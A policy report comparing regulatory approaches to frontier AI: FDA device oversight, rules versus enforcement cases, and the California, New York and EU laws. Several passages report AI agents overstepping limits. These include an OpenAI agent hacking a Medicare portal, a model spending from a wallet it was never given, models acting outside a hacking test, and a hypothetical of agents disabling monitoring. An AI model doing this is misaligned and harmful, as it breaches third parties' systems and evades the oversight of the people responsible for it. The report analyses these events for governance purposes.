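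Few companies have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a study in JAMA Health Forum, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43, or 5.4%, had one. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 90% of the plans had a public list of changes, but only 72% had all four elements the researchers looked for, which included a plan for notifying users.

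The researchers called this a possible "missed opportunity" and said the barriers had not yet been identified. Timing probably explains part of this, since the final guidance came near the end of the second of the three years. Some companies may also have had no major changes planned. Another likely reason is that the FDA wants only a "limited number" of changes in each plan (FDA Law Blog, 2025), and a company has to know what they are before its product reaches the market.

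That last problem would be much worse for frontier AI. A developer can promise that its next model will pass certain tests, but often cannot predict everything the model will be able to do. A plan might still work for narrower updates, such as retraining a model to refuse dangerous requests more often. The developer would have to apply again if the update also made the model better at, say, designing viruses.

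### The attempt to certify companies

Between 2017 and 2022 the FDA's Software Precertification Pilot Program tested a more ambitious idea. The agency would assess whether a company was good at making safe software, and would no longer examine every product in full. Companies that did well would get a shorter product review, or perhaps none for low-risk products, and would give the FDA data on how their products performed in use.

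FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes what went wrong with the pilot. Only nine companies took part, because a federal agency generally needs White House approval to ask the same questions of ten or more. The FDA could not require them to provide any information beyond what existing law required. The companies volunteered a lot anyway, but they worked so differently that the FDA struggled to turn their information into a consistent method. It found 250 different measures of performance, including customer complaints and how often a company had to withdraw an update.

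The FDA first tried the idea on applications it had already decided. It replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of its assessment of the company. Short summaries left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially those who had not taken part in the assessment. The early assessments had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support decisions about products.

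The FDA then tried the pilot's approach on new applications, but existing law allowed this only through the De Novo route, and few of the companies had a suitable product. Any experimental conditions the FDA attached to one of those products would also have bound every later company with an equivalent product, including companies outside the pilot. This binding effect, which lets a De Novo decision produce a rule, made it very hard to run an experiment.

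The FDA concluded that the programme was impractical without new legislation. It also found that assessing a company could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. This is a warning for anyone who proposes regulating AI companies instead of their models, because a regulator still has to check the products even if a good safety culture makes dangerous ones less likely.

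Three months later Congress passed the law on change control plans, but the law dealt with only one part of the problem. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the specific legal changes it needed to oversee AI devices and report them to Congress.

### What happened when the FDA waited to write a rule

Many hospitals and commercial laboratories design medical tests for use in their own facilities. From the early 1990s the FDA maintained that these tests were devices under a 1976 law, but it generally chose not to enforce the law's requirements for them. The tests were fairly simple at first, but they later included complex genetic tests that laboratories sold nationwide, and the FDA worried that inaccurate results were leading to the wrong treatment.

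In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end this policy in stages over four years. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cited the tests as an example of where courts would decide legal questions for themselves after *Loper Bright*. In March 2025 Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, did so when he struck down the rule in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*. He reasoned that a "device" is a physical product, that a laboratory test is a professional service, and that Congress had passed a separate law on laboratories. The FDA did not appeal and formally removed the rule that September.

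The judge mainly objected to the FDA's reading of the statute, and a court could have raised the same objection in the 1990s. But at that time the FDA could have relied on *Chevron* deference. By waiting, the FDA lost its best legal argument, while a large industry grew up with strong reasons to sue. If an AI regulator is unsure whether its powers cover a new kind of product, it should probably find out early, through a rule or a test case.

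The FDA has since loosened its oversight of some other software. A 2016 law exempts certain programs that make recommendations to doctors, if the doctor can independently review the reasons. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that a program offering only one recommendation did not qualify. In January 2026, it said in new guidance that it would not enforce device requirements against such a program if only one recommendation was clinically appropriate and the program met the other conditions.

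Companies benefited without having to wait for a rule or a decision on their own products. But the FDA has only said that it will not enforce the law, which is also how it treated laboratory tests for decades. A future FDA could reverse this policy after many hospitals already depend on the software.

### Would an "FDA for AI" work?

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms" in 2017, and some members of Congress now want to require government approval of frontier models before release. The usual objection is that the FDA's method depends on knowing what a product is for. The maker of the IDx-DR software said it was for detecting diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes, so the FDA knew what to measure. In a trial with 900 patients, the software identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. The FDA could weigh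 the missed cases against the benefit of finding the disease earlier in many other people.

A general-purpose model has no single intended use. It might write software for one user and answer another's questions about viruses. A regulator therefore has no obvious trial that could show whether the model is "effective", and no defined group of patients whose benefits and risks can be compared.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medicine. The agency normally tests software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA acknowledged that the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical". Covington notes that the FDA would require evaluation of the finished medical device, not the general-purpose model inside it.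 The model's developer could choose to file information with the FDA for device makers to use.

The FDA, which supporters want to copy, does not plan to review general-purpose models, partly because its powers cover only medical devices. This therefore doesn't prove that a different regulator would fail, but it suggests that Congress could not simply give the FDA's procedures to an AI agency and expect them to work.

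One reply is that society already licenses people, whose range of possible behaviour is also enormous. The FDA's paper explores this idea for medical AI, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the agency is considering an approach modelled on medical training and licensing. A product would take standard tests of knowledge and safety, might then work on real cases without affecting patients' care, and would face further tests after release.

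This approach is reasonable for a medical chatbot, because doctors know roughly what competent medical advice looks like. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model, which has no single profession to qualify for. Exams for people also rely on the fact that someone who can solve hard problems can nearly always solve easy ones, but AI models sometimes fail in ways no human expert would.

Supporters have a better reply for catastrophic risks. To check whether a model can do a few very dangerous things, the regulator does not need to know everything the model is for. It could run a trial with a clear endpoint, in which one group of novices attempts difficult laboratory tasks with the model's help and another without it. The regulator would not have to decide whether the model was a good tutor or programmer, since customers can judge that for themselves.

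This answers much of the objection, but the FDA asks whether a product works well enough to justify its known risks, whereas an AI regulator would ask whether a model was too dangerous to release. The regulator could test only for dangers that someone had already thought of. Failing to find a dangerous ability would also be less reassuring if better instructions or new software tools could later bring it out.

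A regulator could accept some of this uncertainty and watch the model closely after release. In its paper, the FDA asks whether more monitoring could make up for less certainty before sale. Lenz points out that the FDA has allowed this trade-off in principle for other devices but has been reluctant in practice. Monitoring would work for a chatbot that gives mediocre advice, because its developer can correct the model. It would be a poor substitute for testing if a single misuse could be catastrophic, or if the developer had published the model for anyone to download.

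The FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, and a frontier AI regulator would probably receive far fewer applications, so workload is a weaker objection to product-by-product review than it might seem. But each review would be much harder, and the regulator would need people who understood the models nearly as well as the developers did.

The AI Now Institute emphasises a different advantage of the FDA's method. A large technology company can treat a fine as a business expense, but it cannot ignore an agency that controls whether it may sell its product. Because the company wants a decision, it also has a strong reason to hand over information. The agency's power also gives companies a reason to influence it. AI Now cites an estimate that fees from regulated companies pay for 65% of the FDA's work, and the agency negotiates with those companies over how it will use the money.

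It is also hard to decide at what stage a frontier AI system should need approval. AI Now asks whether a company should face review for a system it uses only internally. Recent incidents make that question more urgent. The OpenAI model that went rogue was unreleased, so requiring approval before sale would not have stopped it. To prevent a similar incident, a regulator would have to review a model's safeguards before the developer let the model act on the internet, even in a test.

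## What do regulators learn from cases, and what from writing rules?

A regulator can learn in detail what one company did by investigating a case, and it learns what many companies and campaign groups think of a proposal when it writes a rule. Often it can't learn how common a problem is across an industry either way, because the evidence sits in companies' own records, which sometimes nobody has read. In 2026, for example, OpenAI took nearly two months to record that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website.

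### What each method brings in

An agency that investigates a company can demand internal messages, test results and sworn testimony. It can therefore learn embarrassing facts that few companies would volunteer, such as the hotel password in *Wyndham*. But staff collect what they need to prove a violation, which may leave out much of what a safety engineer would want. They usually keep the investigation confidential, and after a settlement the public may see little more than a short complaint. If the agency later writes a rule, it has to publish its main evidence, so it may struggle to use some of the best facts from its confidential investigations.

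Regulators hear from far more people in a rulemaking than in a case. Companies that have done nothing wrong can explain how a requirement would affect them, and commenters catch drafting mistakes, as critics of the SEC's proposal on predictive data analytics did.

But commenters choose what to reveal, and organised groups have the most time and money to comment. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2016) describes industry groups as dominating the EPA's work on toxic air pollution, with little input from the wider public that benefits from it. For a new technology, comments also arrive before anyone has much experience with it. An agency that asked in 2024 about AI agents hacking websites during testing would have received mostly opinions, with very few facts.

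### Why cases are a biased sample

A regulator that relies on cases learns only of harms that somebody noticed. Suppose one company's AI agents break into outside websites 100 times in a year, and the owners notice half the break-ins. The agents also switch off the company's own monitoring 1,000 times, and outsiders hear about 1% of these shutdowns. The regulator learns of 50 break-ins and 10 shutdowns, so it would conclude that break-ins are five times as common as shutdowns, when they are really a tenth as common.

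The agency then picks the cases it can prove, and few of those reach a judge. In Daniel Crane's count of FTC cases, only about a quarter involved a lawsuit or an in-house hearing. The legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein explained in 1984 that because trials are expensive, the two sides tend to settle when they agree on who would win, which leaves mostly close disputes for trial. If the law became much stricter, the close disputes would be about different conduct, but the agency might still win about as often. Its success rate in court is therefore weak evidence of how many companies obey the law. Settlements are also weak evidence, since companies sometimes settle to save money even when the agency's case is weak.

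Cases also rarely show which precautions work, because the regulator doesn't see the companies that had no accident. Suppose it has sued five developers, and all five used AI models to grade their agents' work. If five developers with clean records did the same, the grading may not have caused the accidents, but the regulator wouldn't learn that from its cases.

### Warning companies while the facts are unclear

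An agency can also try to change what companies do without bringing a case or writing a rule, such as by sending a warning letter or having an official give a speech about what the agency will not tolerate. Tim Wu, a law professor, defended this practice in *Agency Threats* (2011), arguing that nobody can judge a method of regulation without looking at the state of the industry. A warning can be a sensible choice when a technology or business model is new and the facts keep changing, but it is much harder to justify in a settled industry.

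Jerry Brito (2014) replied that these threats are completely unenforceable, and that agencies often use informal methods to avoid review and accountability. The two positions are compatible. An agency can easily withdraw a warning if the agency turns out to be wrong, which is useful when it knows little, but no court checks whether it had the power to make the demand.

In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014), law professor Nathan Cortez accepts that agencies may start with threats but objects to relying on them for long. He compares the FDA with the FCC. The FDA published a draft policy on medical software in 1989, never made it final, and withdrew it in 2005. The FCC also began with informal warnings, about how internet providers should treat online traffic, but then turned them into binding rules and enforced them. Cortez thinks the FCC did better. He suggests that an agency worried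 about regulating too early experiment with "timing rules", which control when a requirement starts or ends. For instance, the agency could issue a binding rule that expires after three years unless the agency renews it.

The FCC is an awkward model, though, because later commissioners repealed its internet rules and then brought them back, and an appeals court struck down the restored rules in January 2025. The FCC did at least learn what powers it had, which an agency that only issues warnings may not learn until it most needs to act.

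Wu's argument fits frontier AI well at first, but it has no obvious stopping point. AI may stay unsettled for decades, and by Wu's test an agency could keep issuing warnings throughout. A fixed expiry date handles this better than waiting for the industry to settle, and it forces the agency to review the evidence. By contrast, nobody has to revisit a remark like the FTC chair's comment about audit trails for AI agents.

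### How often agencies revise their rules

The usual objection to an early rule is that the agency will never update it. Wendy Wagner and her co-authors tested this by tracing what happened to 183 rules issued since the mid-1970s under four programmes at EPA, the FCC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

| Programme | Original rules | Revised at least once |
|---|---|---|
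| EPA, toxic air pollution | 81 | 67 (83%) |
| EPA, chemical testing | 21 | 21 (100%) |
| OSHA, workplace safety | 40 | 22 (55%) |
| FCC, broadcasting | 41 | 23 (56%) |
| All four | 183 | 133 (73%) |

The agencies issued 462 revisions, about two and a half for every original rule, which undermines the idea that agencies simply abandon their rules after publishing them. Thomas McGarity, one of the study's co-authors, also wrote the classic account of how rulemaking ossifies. The result does not contradict that account, since writing a new rule can be hard even if adjusting an old one is fairly easy.

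Many revisions were trivial, such as OSHA's change of "of" to "or" in a table. OSHA also changed "should" to "shall" in a standard for concrete construction, which apparently turned a recommendation into a legal duty, but it described the change as correcting a technical error. The count of revisions gives both changes equal weight. It also doesn't measure how quickly the agencies reacted to new evidence or whether the revised rules worked better.

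Only about a third of the revisions went through full notice and comment. Agencies can skip it for minor changes by claiming "good cause". This speeds up updates but also lets companies negotiate changes before anyone else hears about them. EPA revised its chemical testing rules mostly by agreement with manufacturers, and typically published the results later in an annual batch. Wagner and colleagues warn that revisions driven by outside pressure may favour well-organised groups. An AI regulator could use this shortcut to fix an ambiguous definition, but probably not to lower a threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, because that would bring new companies under the rule.

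The study also suggests that cases and rules can complement each other, because experience with individual companies can show an agency where its rules are wrong. It quotes two Transportation Department lawyers who observed that an agency often decides to change a rule after an accident, or after its investigators and lawyers have trouble enforcing it.

### Planning to learn

Agencies in these examples mostly revised rules when somebody complained or something broke. Under planned adaptation, an agency decides in advance to review a rule and arranges to collect the evidence it will need. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for this approach in US environmental, health and safety regulation. They started from the principle that old rules should match what experts know today.

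*Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) lists EPA's standards for fine particles (PM2.5) among the successes. In 1997 EPA set its first limits on these particles, which come from sources such as engines and power stations. The evidence that they killed people was strong but disputed, and rested heavily on two large studies. The government scheduled the review that the law requires every five years, built a national network of monitors and paid for a major research programme. Independent scientists reanalysed the two studies and largely confirmed their results. In 2006 EPA cut the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre. The review finished four years late, so even this success depended on more than the legal deadline, but EPA had much better evidence for its decision than in 1997.

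Oye uses the Space Shuttle as one of his cautionary tales. NASA inspected the shuttle's booster rockets after each flight and held a formal review before the next one. In 1981, after the second flight, it found that hot gas had damaged a rubber seal. It saw more damage on later flights but came to treat this as an acceptable risk, partly because no seal had failed completely. In January 1986 a seal failed, and the seven people aboard *Challenger* died.

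NASA had scheduled reviews and plenty of data, but it had not committed to stop flying if the damage reached a certain level. It was also judging its own programme, under pressure to keep to its launch schedule. AI developers are in a similar position when they decide for themselves whether a minor incident is a warning. A regulator that wants to learn from small failures should decide beforehand which results would make it tighten the rules, and should not leave the developer to interpret them.

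### What regulators could see of the 2026 AI incidents

The break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from them. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia.

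| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing "billions" of old runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email during a daily check |
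| September 15 | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the incident on September 23. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent reached patient records or personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged it should have told the government sooner.

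A regulator that waited for cases would have had no reason to act on this breach from June through August, because the victim did not know about it. The regulator might have started investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack in July, as California's attorney general did. But a subpoena served that month might have produced only a huge set of logs in which OpenAI itself had not yet found the Medicare breach.

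Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's other incidents comes from the company, which began publishing reports under a new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October 16 it had published 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The earliest dated from January and most were from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose most of them until months later. In one case from June 26, which OpenAI discovered in September, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent money from it to complete a test. In another, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader did not consistently flag this behaviour, so it might have missed similar incidents.

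Anthropic's disclosures raise the same difficulty. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour, including running commands on a server through a basic software flaw and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency involved, and called the impact minimal. It did not name the organisations publicly, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason, but an enforcement agency that had not been briefed or notified would have had little to check the company's assessment against.

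These reports are a small and probably unrepresentative selection. In late September, Axios reported that leading AI companies were examining tens of thousands of episodes (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Many may prove harmless, but a regulator reading only the published cases could not tell whether OpenAI had more accidents than its competitors or was just more open about them.

Rules written a year earlier might not have helped either, since even California's AI safety law did not cover the OpenAI hack.

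The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, learned about the problem more directly. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report on August 4, when the Australian government still did not know about the Medicare incident.

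A regulator can calculate a failure rate of 21% under known conditions from those 43 runs, but cannot calculate a rate from 19 selected cases. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the institute had set a hacking task and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The test also shows that public bodies can cause accidents themselves. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in such tests.

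### Why reports and access matter under either method

Mandatory incident reports would help a regulator that brings cases choose which companies to investigate, and would help one that writes rules see which failures recur. Some frontier AI laws already require such reports, but how much a regulator would learn depends on the details of those requirements.

If Australia had required OpenAI to report the breach within three days of discovering it, the government would have heard by August 15, counting from August 12. That is almost four weeks earlier than it did, but still eight weeks after the break-in. A reporting deadline cannot speed up discovery, and it may even slow it down, because a company that searches its logs less carefully has less to report. A useful law would also require developers to keep detailed logs and check them regularly. The government would also need someone to read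 the reports, since OpenAI's email sat unread for a day and a half and senior officials learned of it only about a week later.

Regulators also need to know how many runs a company searched and how, because a search can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a case. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three incidents in July. In August, while preparing files for METR, the outside evaluator, staff found transcripts that the scan had missed, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

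Anthropic, not METR, found the missing transcripts that revealed the fourth incident, because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider. An investigator with a legal right to see such records could prompt the same kind of search at companies that would never invite METR in. All four incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built and that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. A case against Anthropic might reveal this, but only a regulator that could question other developers would learn whether they had used the same faulty tests.

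Companies may resist giving this access if every document could become evidence against them. Aviation has partly solved this problem. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but doesn't write safety rules or impose fines, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue with evidence from other sources. A body that investigated AI incidents under similar limits would probably get franker answers from engineers, and it could share its findings with agencies that write rules and agencies that bring cases.

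## Which approach do frontier AI laws take?

The frontier AI laws enacted so far rely mostly on disclosure. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents, but each developer decides what its policy requires. The European Union goes further by imposing a general duty to reduce serious risks and letting a regulator order a model off the market. None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, though one bill in Congress would.

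### SB 1047: a broad duty with late penalties

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harms.

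The bill had started out stricter. An April version, California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers and required a senior executive to certify compliance to it each year under penalty of perjury. In August legislators removed the new agency and the perjury clause. They also narrowed the attorney general's power to seek fines, which in the final version generally covered only violations that caused injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for a change of this kind, arguing that the state should hold companies responsible for catastrophes instead of deciding in advance which precautions they needed.

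The attorney general could still have asked a court to stop a dangerous release before it caused a disaster. But a developer that skipped its tests and caused no harm would probably have paid nothing. The fine for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or about $10 million for the cheapest model covered. That is a serious penalty for poor testing but tiny compared with the damage from a catastrophe.

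From 2027, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation. Newsom objected mainly to that definition. He thought a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### SB 53: companies write their own rules

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the new law took effect on January 1, 2026. The two work quite differently, although Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 has no duty of reasonable care. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the phrase "due care" appears only in the legislature's opening findings.

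The Act instead requires each large developer to write its own rules. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerously capable, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The legislature chose the subjects, but it did not list any tests or say when a model is too dangerous to release.

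Suppose one developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model. If the developer skips a test, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million, even if the model harms nobody. A rival whose framework promises only to "consider" outside testing could skip it for a similar model without breaking its promise.

California therefore chose a modest duty that it can enforce from the first day over a demanding one that it could have enforced mostly after harm had occurred. Courts should find the modest duty easier to apply, since a developer can hardly claim that it lacked notice of its own policy. But a developer can weaken its policy if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

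The Act's penalties are small. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Large developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single fine can't exceed 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish basic information and report incidents, but the Act's penalty clause does not mention them. This group would include a heavily funded start-up with a very capable model and no sales.

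Legislators also made several kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. A developer that loses control of a model generally has to tell the state only if someone is killed or injured, or if the harm comes from a "catastrophic risk". That term means the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

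The one kind of incident that developers must report even if it causes no harm is a model deceiving them to get around their controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. These definitions help explain why the law did not cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, and they would probably exclude the Medicare breach too. California's attorney general could still sue OpenAI in November, because claims that a company misled and endangered the public do not require a reportable incident.

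Only the legislature can change the Act's definitions, including the 10^26 threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

### The RAISE Act: similar duties, with a regulator

New York also moved from a broad standard to disclosure. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

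Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. It closely tracks California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes, and no longer includes the ban. Legislators had already dropped a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York cannot enforce the Act until it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

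New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. But New York copied California's definition of an incident, so it will mostly get earlier reports of the same rare events. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, a developer violates the law if it breaks its own framework, even if no harm results.

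New York's more important addition is a regulator that can write rules. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can add reporting and publication requirements that "facilitate safety and transparency". The office could probably require reports of near misses, while California would need a new statute to do so. It probably could not restore the ban on unreasonably risky releases, because the ban is not a disclosure requirement.

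A large developer must also file a statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The statement mostly identifies the company's owners and contacts, and the Act sets no safety test for accepting it, so the requirement only resembles a licence. After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The large developers share the office's running costs, which makes it less dependent on the state budget, but its officials will have to resist influence from the companies that fund it, a problem the FDA also faces.

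### The EU: a broad duty, a code and strong powers

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that these companies must evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

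The Act does not specify how much risk reduction is enough. Much of that detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to comply "another way" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. They agreed, among other things, to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when risks become unacceptable (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

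Like California, the EU lets each developer write its own safety framework, but the European Commission can decide that the framework is inadequate. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model and require the company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore owe up to €600 million. The Commission does not have to show that anyone suffered harm.

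These powers apply to individual companies, so the EU depends heavily on case-by-case decisions, even though people usually think of the AI Act as a rulebook. Companies face less uncertainty because they can learn from the Code roughly what the AI Office expects before it opens a case.

### How computing thresholds age

All three enacted laws determine which models they cover partly by the amount of computing power used in training. A developer can estimate this amount before training starts, and outsiders can roughly check it from the number of chips, but neither is possible for most dangerous abilities.

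Computing power is only a proxy for danger, and a fixed threshold can err in both directions. As chips get cheaper, more models that nobody considers dangerous will cross it. As training methods improve, developers can build dangerous models without crossing it. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, far below the threshold in California and New York and just above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

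Caputo also objects that a training threshold does not count the computation a model does when it answers a question, which gives "reasoning" models much of their ability. California and New York do count later rounds of training, such as fine-tuning, which closes part of the gap. Caputo was writing in early 2025, amid reports that the initial, most expensive stage of training was bringing smaller gains. The objection holds even if those reports were wrong, because it requires only that developers have other ways to make models more capable.

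The three laws differ most in what happens when the threshold gets old:

- **California and New York:** a model below 10^26 operations is outside the law, however dangerous it is. The legislature has to change the number.
- **EU:** a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to have systemic risk, but its developer can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model because of its capabilities. It can change the number itself through a "delegated act", unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

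The Commission put a third figure in its guidelines, which are even easier to change. They treat a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* explains.

The EU's design is better because it pairs a clear numerical threshold with a way to correct mistakes about individual models. But Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. The AI Office has limited staff, and designating a model below the threshold takes work, so a developer whose model falls just under it may escape attention unless something goes wrong.

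### The first European cases

In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when talks fall short. On August 24, three weeks after it gained those powers, it sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

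The incidents involving AI agents then made the requests more urgent. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

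By December 6 the European Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could open formal proceedings that month, though a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) says the decision may slip into January.

A case would have to settle whether the Act applies to a model still in testing. Constantin cites lawyers who say that an exemption for research puts such tests outside the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market". The Commission replies that a developer's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired.

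The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy, since a model can break into other companies' systems before anyone sells it. But the exemption is in the statute, and the companies could challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission would have a stronger legal case if it focused on how the companies manage risks from models already on sale and used the incidents as evidence of weak controls.

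A fine for failing to report an incident would be harder to defend. A Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that hosts software packages. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Commission could clarify the threshold much faster by issuing guidance than by winning a case.

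Staffing may limit the AI Office as much as the law does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That might be enough to examine a few frontier developers, but not to supervise more than 30 companies closely.

The Office's strongest powers are also awkward to use against a testing accident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut the model down and switched to another. He suggested that regulators specify which precautions they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem.

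### Washington: pressure, promises and bills

Congress has passed no comparable law, and President Trump has tried to discourage the states from passing theirs. In December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with those laws could lose some broadband funding. The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy also resulted from the order.

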